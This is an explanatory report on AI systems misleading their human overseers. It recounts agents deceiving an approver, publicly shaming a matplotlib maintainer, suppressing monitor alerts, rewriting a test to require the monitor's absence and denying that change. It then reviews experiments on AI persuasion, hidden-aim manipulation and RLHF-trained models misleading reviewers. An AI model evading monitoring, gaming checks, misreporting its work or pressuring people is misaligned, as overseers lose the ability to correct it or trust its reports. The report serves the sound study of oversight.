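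### Did the test produce the behaviour?

AISI disabled safeguards, gave the agents open internet access, and did not tell them to leave real people alone. Some agents working on the harder of the two ranges received the prompt for the easier one, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Willison, a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this set-up attacked real targets.

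Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Human hackers routinely deceive people, so her point applies to the invented reviewer as well as the malware.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, replies that agents have repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Several developers have the same problem despite enormous commercial incentives to fix it. AISI's evidence partly supports him. In some runs the agent took an unauthorised route even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation.

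It is also unclear whether the agent thought the maintainer was real. In its reasoning, it sometimes treated the setting as the real world and sometimes as part of the test. If it thought he was a character in the exercise, deceiving him was more like making a move in a game than betraying someone. That would be mildly reassuring about the model's motives but much less so about its safety, because an agent that can mistake a real approver for a fictional one may deceive the real one.

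The incident is strong evidence that a current model can keep deceiving an approver for many hours without being instructed to, but weak evidence about how often a maintenance scheduler would try the same thing.

An AI agent has also pressured a person outside the laboratory, with no security exercise involved. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. After the project rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh. The post put pressure on his willingness to refuse rather than on his beliefs about the code. Shambaugh responded with his own public account. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this, although outsiders have to trust that he released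 the right ones.

### The monitor that the agent said it had not removed

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed on its Alignment Research Blog that agents had misled the company's staff in two cases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. The agents were doing ordinary programming and ran on models already available to the public, so AISI's special test conditions cannot explain what they did.

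Both cases involved a *misalignment monitor*, a program that watches AI agents for behavior that conflicts with what people want. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reconstructs the events. On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack, the company's chat system, and told it not to post there while searching. When the monitor stalled, the agent at first concluded that the ban on posting did not cover automatic safety alerts. A *subagent*, a second agent working under it, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts.

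The main agent then reversed itself and ordered the alerts suppressed, and the subagent emptied their recipient lists. The monitor went on recording its findings, but no human received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. It did not mention the suppressed alerts, which he most needed to know about. The security team's empty inbox was also misleading, since it normally means that the monitor has found nothing.

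In the 6 October case, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the existing tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent passed the work to a subagent, it softened this instruction to keeping the monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both the Astra agent and its subagent then took that wording as permission to drop the monitoring.

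Astra also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent, so anyone who relied on the new test would have seen it pass. Astra reported that the work was done but did not mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said that it had not.

Nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI rated neither case at its highest severity, the only level that immediately pages its security team. It has since instructed its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work that agents launch, and to shut down any work that lacks an adequate one.

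OpenAI said its agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" its internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The innocent explanation is that the agents followed instructions too literally. One was told to send no messages and the other to match a reference, and each took its instruction too far. OpenAI suggests that this may be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The worrying explanation is that the models tend to avoid monitoring and look for a justification for doing so.

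Literal-mindedness does not explain every detail. The Sol agent began with the sensible reading of its instruction and then abandoned it. Astra was explicitly told to keep the monitor, but weakened the wording itself. An instruction to copy code also doesn't explain why Astra gave a false answer to a direct question. Astra may have lost track of what its subagent had changed, in which case its denial was an honest mistake, but that is only a guess. OpenAI admits that it does not yet have "a satisfying explanation".

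OpenAI plans three kinds of test. In *paired evaluations*, an agent does the same job twice with one detail changed. For example, the reference code might lack a monitor in one version and an ordinary logging tool in the other. Over-literal copying is the more likely cause if agents drop both equally often, while avoidance of monitoring is more likely if they drop the monitor more often. OpenAI also plans to restart agents many times from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and to examine the activity inside the models.

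### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often AI systems mislead their overseers, partly because the best collections of cases are not random samples. Earlier tests relied heavily on artificial settings. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic reported that none was "egregiously misaligned", but that all behaved in concerning ways in simulations.

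*Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the ones it found most interesting, and 21 from Anthropic's published safety reports. The selection therefore depends partly on what companies publish.

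METR found it somewhat reassuring that no agent in the catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. OpenAI's October disclosures make this less reassuring. The Slack agent left the monitor's records intact, but people would have had to read them without an alert prompting them to look.

Measuring how often a model misbehaves requires counting ordinary tasks as well as bad ones. OpenAI came closer to this when it simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement, but the number of serious cases can still go up if the company gives Astra more than twice as much work.

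The widest count comes from the study that includes the matplotlib case. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched the social network X for posts in which users shared conversations with AI systems. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat. The search covered October 2025 to March 2026 and found 3,391,950 posts.

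A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one from its text and screenshots, under instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 5 out of 9 meant that there was clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and that an innocent explanation was less plausible. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged reports of the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

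The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and posts expressing general annoyance with AI rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints does not explain the result. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude's scores matched the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts' scores matched each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

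Even so, the figure does not show that deception of overseers rose fivefold. The study counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes openly ignoring an instruction. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the level at which the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. The comparison with other posts adjusts for people talking more about AI, but not for people giving agents longer and riskier work. If use of agents grew quickly that winter, incidents could have multiplied without any model becoming less honest.

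Screenshots can also be faked, although the scoring penalised posts that looked like jokes or promotion. Undercounting is a larger problem, because somebody had to notice each incident and post it on X. The count would miss a case where a supervisor signed a slanted summary and never learned it was slanted.

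## How easily human judgement is swayed: the experiments

Experiments can measure effects that incident reports miss, because researchers know which advice was slanted even when the people who took it don't. Researchers can also compare the results with those of similar people given honest advice. In recent trials, AI systems changed people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders did, and an assistant with a hidden aim sharply increased the share of people who switched to a bad option. Few of those people expressed suspicion. But most participants were members of the public with very little at stake, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be on trained overseers.

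### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The team included researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

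The AI persuaders shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how the humans compared.

| Human persuaders | Shift beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
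| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans competed for a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 275 people measured individually had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and response speeds, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

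Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. An overseer therefore shouldn't rely on a feeling that something is wrong. At the invented chemical plant, a scheduler could give the supervisor 37 reasons for postponing a valve test, and she wouldn't have time to check most of them. A length limit would help, but even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

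The fourth experiment tested whether the effect extends to real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after chatting with either an AI or a professional canvasser. On average, those who chatted with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who chatted with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters a great deal for an election campaign but much less for an approval, because the supervisor signs the same day and the approval stands even after her opinion reverts.

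These results concern persuasion, which is not always manipulation. The researchers told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, and an adviser who changes someone's mind with true and relevant facts has done nothing wrong. But the experiments show how much influence an AI system could misuse.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of misuse in a randomised trial with 233 people. Each participant read about an invented situation, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, and rated four options. One was best for the person described and the other three were harmful. The participant then discussed the choice with an assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

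All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first had instructions to help the user. The second had a secret instruction to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, with 100 points for success and none if the user chose the best option. The third had the same secret aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

In the emotional scenarios, 12.8% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the honest assistant, compared with 42.3% after one with the secretly steered assistant. Adding the list of techniques made almost no difference (41.5%). In the shopping scenarios, both manipulative assistants produced harmful shifts about 60% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the honest assistant here, 28.3% in the results and 35.8% in the abstract, but the gap is large with either figure.

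Most people who dealt with a manipulative assistant found it helpful. In the shopping scenarios, 86.8% of participants found the simpler version helpful, compared with 97.5% for the honest assistant. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, but 13.2% of participants mentioned signs of them in the simpler version and 28.9% in the version with techniques. With roughly 40 people in each group, those figures represent about five and eleven people. The techniques may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

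Anthropic examined the same trade-off between influence and suspicion in *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024). In its "human decision sabotage" test, people made a fictional business decision with help from a model that was secretly steering them towards the wrong choice. A more aggressive version of the model misled more people but also aroused more suspicion. The 2025 trial suggests that greater influence doesn't always arouse more suspicion, because the gentler assistant did as much harm as the other one.

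Google DeepMind then ran much larger experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, split an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented health supplements. Some then talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Others read a set of cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted written material.

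One version of the chatbot had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, while the other was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side changed sides, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Topic | Slanted cards | Chatbot told not to deceive | Chatbot told to manipulate |
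|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In investment and public policy, the hidden goal had a large effect, but the additional effect of the instruction to manipulate was too small to rule out chance. The instruction did clearly change what the chatbot wrote. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic with the instruction, compared with 8.8% without it. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change of opinion. A monitor that counts manipulative phrases could therefore miss the conversations that most change people's decisions.

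On health, by contrast, the chatbot told not to deceive did no better than the cards, and participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because Akbulut and colleagues presented them as reviews from other users.

Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". The average was between 3.5 and 3.7 for investment and public policy, which suggests that people tended to see a deliberately one-sided chatbot as fairly balanced.

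### Misleading explanations

An explanation can make an AI system's false recommendation more convincing, although developers often suggest that systems should explain their recommendations so that people can check them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found this effect in an experiment with 1,192 people, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

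For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The verdict had the larger effect, but the explanation increased it considerably. The researchers had selected the most coherent explanations, which probably increased their effect, but GPT-3 was far weaker than current models.

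People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely than others to believe it when it came with a deceptive explanation. Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking had no clear advantage. Danry and colleagues asked participants afterwards how much they trusted the system, but not whether they had suspected it of deceiving them.

Illogical explanations, which would not have supported the verdict even if true, were less effective at making people believe false headlines. Training overseers to look for gaps in logic is therefore worthwhile, although it would not expose an omission like the one at the plant.

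### Reviewers who check finished work

Overseers often judge work that an AI system has already done. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this task before and after training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They wanted to know whether ordinary training could make a model more misleading when nobody had asked it to deceive.

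The researchers recruited 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each saw the model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another ten people, all computer science or electronic engineering students, had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

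Training the model made reviewers approve more of its work, although the work was barely more accurate. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. In another version, which trained the model on a more general measure of human preferences, it rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, the increase was 18 percentage points. Reviewers also became more confident in their wrong judgements, so they were unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

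In a pilot study for the programming task, reviewers wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and the tests were simple. The researchers imitated these reviewers by rewarding the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed on harder cases. It also made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and its code became harder to read. In the reading task, it learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

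The study gives some real numbers for the feedback loop at the invented plant, where leaving out failed tests benefits the scheduler until reviewers catch about a third of the omissions. In the first version of the reading task, reviewers caught 59% of the wrong answers before the system's training and only 35% afterwards. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the study shows that a catch rate can fall as a system adapts to its reviewers. A plant that measured its reviewers' catch rate only once, before the scheduler's latest training, could badly overestimate how many omissions they now catch.

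The model that Wen and colleagues used was small, even for 2024. The DeepMind and AISI trials used much stronger models, but those models got their aims from instructions. The trials show that newer models can influence people more than a leaflet or a human expert can, but they do not show how often ordinary training produces misleading work.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence. A system can trigger it without manipulating anyone, simply by being wrong. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to assign breast scans to the standard categories doctors use to decide whether a patient needs further tests. Each scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

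The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group scored 82% and 46%, so experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even this group got most of those cases wrong. The radiologists could see the evidence against the suggestion in the scan in front of them. The sample was small and the setting artificial, but these were qualified people doing their normal kind of work.

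Automation bias makes manipulation easier. If the supervisor at the plant already tends to accept the scheduler's recommendations, the scheduler can get her to accept one about the valve without arguing for it, as long as it gives her no reason to look more closely.

### Would trained overseers do better?

None of the persuasion or manipulation trials above recruited licensed plant operators, safety inspectors or certifiers. The radiologists are the nearest equivalent, but they received incorrect advice that did not adapt or respond to their objections. Any estimate of how easily overseers are swayed therefore depends on how their work differs from the participants' tasks.

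Overseers' most important advantage over the participants in these experiments is that they can check what they are told. DeepMind's participants could not leave their browser window during the policy study, because the researchers did not want them to discover that the charities were fictitious. In the 2025 trial by Sabour and colleagues, the products had no names or brands to look up. Under those conditions it is fairly reasonable to defer to an assistant that seems to know more. The plant's supervisor can ask for the original test sheets, and a single failed test could outweigh the whole conversation. However, this protects her only if she is in the habit of asking, and the evidence on explanations suggests that a fluent account makes people less inclined to doubt.

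Procedures also help, especially ones that leave no room for argument. A British rule, for example, allows a pressure-equipment examination to be postponed only once, however persuasive the case for a second delay. Participants in the trials had no such rules to follow.

Expertise probably helps, but less than professionals might hope. In the AISI and Oxford experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The difference is modest, and it reflects the AI's advantage over human persuaders rather than how well the better-informed participants resisted persuasion. The radiologists' results are better evidence that real expertise protects people, but they also show that the protection is far from complete.

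The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. People may think more carefully when a mistake could kill someone than when it could cost them a pound. But an overseer also faces pressures that the volunteers did not, such as a production target, a queue of other approvals and a manager who wants an answer. Students given ten minutes to judge a program missed many errors, and the supervisor has about the same time to judge a recommendation based on 400 valves.

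A shift in opinion also changes a decision only if it moves the person past the point at which she would say yes. Suppose the supervisor approves a postponement when her confidence in the valve is above 50 on a 100-point scale. A 13-point shift changes her decision if she starts at 45 but not if she starts at 20. An AI system would therefore have most influence over borderline approvals, which are the cases where a plant needs human judgement. In the policy conversations, 48% of participants who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

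Repeated exposure could make overseers either more careful or more trusting. A supervisor who has caught an error by the scheduler may check it more closely for months, while one who has approved 200 sound recommendations has good reason to trust the next one and may give it less attention. The persuasion and manipulation trials did not test this, because no adviser in them built up a long record of good advice before misleading anyone.

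## Defining manipulation so that it can be logged

A log needs a test that two people would apply the same way to the same event, using evidence they can obtain. Suppose the safety engineer and the company auditor at the invented plant both find that a maintenance summary left out failed valve tests. The engineer records manipulation, and the auditor records a software fault. Both labels are defensible, but if everyone chooses their own, nobody can count the events, compare plants or tell whether a fix has worked.

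### Incentive, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions of manipulation and finds that they draw on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Engineers can look for one by diagramming causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's output through the supervisor's beliefs to the system's score, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. The plant's scheduler has this incentive because it earns a point for every approval. But it has the same incentive when it writes an honest summary, so this criterion cannot separate honest summaries from dishonest ones. Engineers also can't use the scoring rule to detect manipulative habits that a model learned by imitating human writing.

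*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, since someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded. To apply this criterion, an investigator must ask the overseer what she noticed. She may be mistaken, or she may agree that something was hidden because the question suggests it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. Few overseers know how an AI system arrives at its advice, so under a loose definition of covertness, all of that advice is covert.

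*Harm* means that someone is worse off than they would have been without the system's action. When a system changes political opinions, people disagree about which changes are harmful. They would mostly agree about harm at a chemical plant, but a log that included only cases where harm had occurred would omit most of the postponements it was meant to record.

### Why intent cannot be the test

Intent is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One stricter version, inspired by criminal law, requires that the system had an alternative, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited. The plant could show that the scheduler had an alternative, because the scheduler could have listed the failures, and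 that it benefited, because it earned a point. Whether the scheduler foresaw the supervisor's mistake depends on what happens inside the model, which the plant cannot inspect.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish between deception that comes from a body or a habit and deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks its target believes. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of how she expects her opponent to react.

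One example from Smith and colleagues resembles the case of the plant's scheduler. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues cannot tell from this behaviour whether the model planned to fool the monitor or had acquired a reflex, though they suspect a reflex.

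Experiments can help distinguish manipulation from habit or a fault. If the dog keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, habit is the more likely explanation. Engineers could rerun the scheduler on the same records after telling it that the supervisor has already read the test sheets. If it now lists the failures, its omissions may depend on what she knows, although mentioning the test sheets could also have prompted it to include them. If it still omits them, a habit or a fault is more likely. A model sometimes states a plan outright in its written reasoning, and Smith and colleagues consider that good evidence for current models. The absence of such a statement proves little, because a model may deceive without writing down a plan.

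Some false statements come from indifference to the truth rather than from honest mistakes or planned lies. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small shopping assistant to please its users. Among cases where the assistant's own information showed that a product lacked the feature a user wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. Its internal estimates of the truth had not worsened to the same degree, so it had mostly stopped reporting what it had reason to believe. Liang and colleagues measure this indifference by how closely a model's claims track the probabilities it assigns to them. The measure requires those probabilities and a large set of statements, so it can describe a system but cannot classify a single log entry.

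Carroll and colleagues warn that a definition without intent would cover a system that misled someone once, by accident. That would be a serious flaw in a criminal law, but an entry in a hazard log isn't an accusation. The definition that Akbulut and colleagues used at Google DeepMind does require a system to undermine someone's reasoning "deliberately". This was workable in their experiments because they had written the chatbot's hidden goal themselves, but a plant operator doesn't have that knowledge of a system's goals.

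### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have tried to define manipulation by how it works on its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into three groups.

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow, because it excludes a slanted summary that a supervisor reads and reasons about. A looser version counts every non-rational influence, but that includes graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative.

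Another account treats manipulation as trickery that puts someone in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or excessive attention to something unimportant. This fits both the slanted summary and a flood of alerts that distracts the supervisor from the one that matters. It doesn't fit nagging, because a supervisor who gives in to the third reminder may have no false beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether the state of mind must be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. Logging has to be based on the facts, because relying on the manipulator's opinion brings back the problem of intent.

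Defining manipulation as pressure short of coercion includes nagging but excludes leaving out information without saying so. Pressure is also hard to distinguish from relevant information. For example, "Refusing this will cost £50,000" puts pressure on a supervisor, but it may also be true and something they ought to know.

Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery or pressure, while others doubt that any definition covers every case. Anne Barnhill, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests identifying the feature of an influence that makes people suspicious and asking whether that feature is a problem. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, similarly lists features such as hidden aims and the exploitation of weaknesses without requiring all of them. This approach suits a log because an engineer can record that a summary omitted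 four failed tests without first defining manipulation.

### Three workable definitions

Under a **content-based definition**, a system manipulates an overseer if it states something false or leaves out something material. To apply it, an investigator compares what the overseer saw with the original records and decides which facts were material.

Suppose the original sheets for the plant's valve type show five failures in 50 yearly tests, or a rate of 0.1 per year, but the summary lists only one failure, which implies a rate of 0.02. The omission is material because it moves the estimate below 0.05, the supervisor's limit for a two-year interval. If the summary had listed four failures, the estimate would be 0.08 and she would still refuse the two-year interval, so omitting the fifth would be an error but not a material one.

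The definition of manipulation has to include omissions. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which four AI agents choose between four rooms, and only one agent knows which room carries a penalty. They counted silence as deception when the other agents needed the information, and found deception in 73% of 392 runs. Only one run fell into their category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Each run went into a single category, so others may also have contained lies, but a log that recorded only false statements would probably miss most of the deception.

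*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) turns the content definition into a scoring method. An AI system splits the background information into single facts and gives each a weight from 1 (peripheral) to 3 (decisive). For each fact, it then gives the response four scores from 0 to 1, for how far the response omits or buries the fact, falsifies it, steers away from it and obscures it. The fact's score is the average of those four, and the final index is the weighted average over all the facts.

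This index works well as a research measure but could mislead plant staff. Suppose a summary should cover three facts: the failed tests (weight 3), the contractor's absence (2) and the valve's location (1). It omits the failures completely but is otherwise perfect. The failures score 1 for omission and 0 on the other three scales, so their average is 0.25, and the final index is (3 × 0.25) ÷ 6, or 0.125. Cai and colleagues found that averaging worked better than taking the worst score, because models tend to spread out their distortions. For a log, however, one decisive omission should be enough to justify an entry.

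**By process**, a system manipulates an overseer if its influence would stop working once the overseer knew how it worked. The philosopher Alan Strudler similarly described influence that works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. To measure this, investigators could give one group of supervisors the summary alone and another the same summary with a note explaining how the scheduler produced it. If 80% of the first group approve the delay and only 20% of the second do, most of the influence depended on concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a related design, testing whether an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics reduces the change in users' beliefs.

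The result depends heavily on what the note covers. A note that lists only which records the scheduler used and which it left out will expose an omission but won't counter flattery. If supervisors also learn from it that the scheduler earns a point for each approval, the flattery may stop working, but they may also distrust a sound recommendation. The process definition would then count honest advice as manipulation.

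Under an **outcome-based definition**, a system manipulates an overseer if she decides differently than she would have with the full evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses a version of this in experiments, labeling a conversation with a dishonest agent as deceptive if the participant abandons a correct answer or loses more than 20 percent of their confidence in it. The researchers knew the right answer and had asked for the participant's view beforehand. A plant usually has neither piece of information, so it would have to show the full file to other supervisors and see what they decide. Those supervisors would need more than ten minutes, because someone rushing through 400 valve histories may decide worse than someone with a good summary.

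This definition covers any kind of influence, including pressure. But it includes cases where the scheduler copied a contractor's misprint, and it leaves out every attempt that fails. For example, the invented reviewer in the AI Security Institute's July exercise would not count, because the maintainer refused the malicious code.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to cases from the plant. In every case except the correct argument, we assume that the supervisor would have refused the postponement if she had seen the full evidence and had time to consider it.

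| Case | Content | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: the scheduler does not read the field that contains the failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selective summary: true figures from the best three years of ten | Yes, if omissions count | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasive and correct argument for a safe delay | No | No, unless the note mentions the reward | No |
| Flattery alongside an accurate summary | No | Only if the note mentions the reward | Yes |
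| Flood of 300 true alerts that buries one about the valve | Only if burying a fact counts | Usually no | Yes |

All three definitions include honest mistakes. That is acceptable in a hazard record, because the people running the plant need to know that its supervisor approved a dangerous delay based on bad information. This is a problem only if the entry also implies a motive, which is a good reason to record motive separately.

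A log should not simply measure how far an adviser changed someone's mind, because a persuasive argument may also be correct. A supervisor who learns that the valve is nearly new, for example, has a good reason to change her mind.

The content definition misses flattery, and people disagree about when flattery becomes excessive. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure flattery across many conversations without establishing intent. For a single event, the investigator can keep the exact words and show other supervisors the same summary with and without the praise.

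The flood of alerts is the hardest case to separate from ordinary operation. A plant upset can set off hundreds of genuine alarms in minutes, and the supervisor may miss the important one even though no system has misled her. She also knows she is overloaded, so disclosure would change little. An investigator could check whether the system sends more alerts when it needs an approval than at other times with similar plant conditions.

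### How well raters agree

Most studies of rater agreement report *kappa*, which adjusts for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two engineers each label 10 of 100 summaries as misleading, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 90 summaries, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters agreed 95.57% of the time on one behaviour but scored only 0.101 on alpha, a similar measure. A high percentage of agreement therefore doesn't show that labels are reliable at a plant where misleading summaries are rare.

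Raters agree best on narrow questions that they can answer from the record. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) had raters identify the move a model's message announced, for comparison with the move the model made. A human and an AI rater reached a kappa of 0.898. For Cai and colleagues, two experts labelled 600 responses as deceptive or honest and reached a kappa of 0.836. For responses about education, the figure fell to 0.554, because the experts found it hard to separate vague wording meant to mislead from simplification meant to teach. Maintenance summaries also simplify, so the plant could well have the same problem.

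Agreement is lower when people must decide whether a conversation is manipulative. Kappa for human dialogue was 0.596 in *MentalManip* (2024), 0.52 in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) and 0.429 in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025). For courtroom dialogues, *CLAIM* (2025) reports 0.68 on whether manipulation occurred but an alpha of 0.41 on which technique the speaker used. Three researchers rated 24 AI outputs for sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness, in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), and their agreement was 0.111. Liang and colleagues recruited large panels and found similarly low agreement, with alphas between 0.03 and 0.18 on categories that included true but misleading statements.

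These studies used different material and raters, so the comparison is rough. *Lies We Can See* (2026) is also a clear exception, because people had to infer intent from game logs and still reached 0.792. But they were labelling the conduct of characters with the role of imposter, so they already knew who had a reason to deceive.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) acknowledges about its own AI judges. Two engineers who trust the same faulty database will agree on the same wrong answer.

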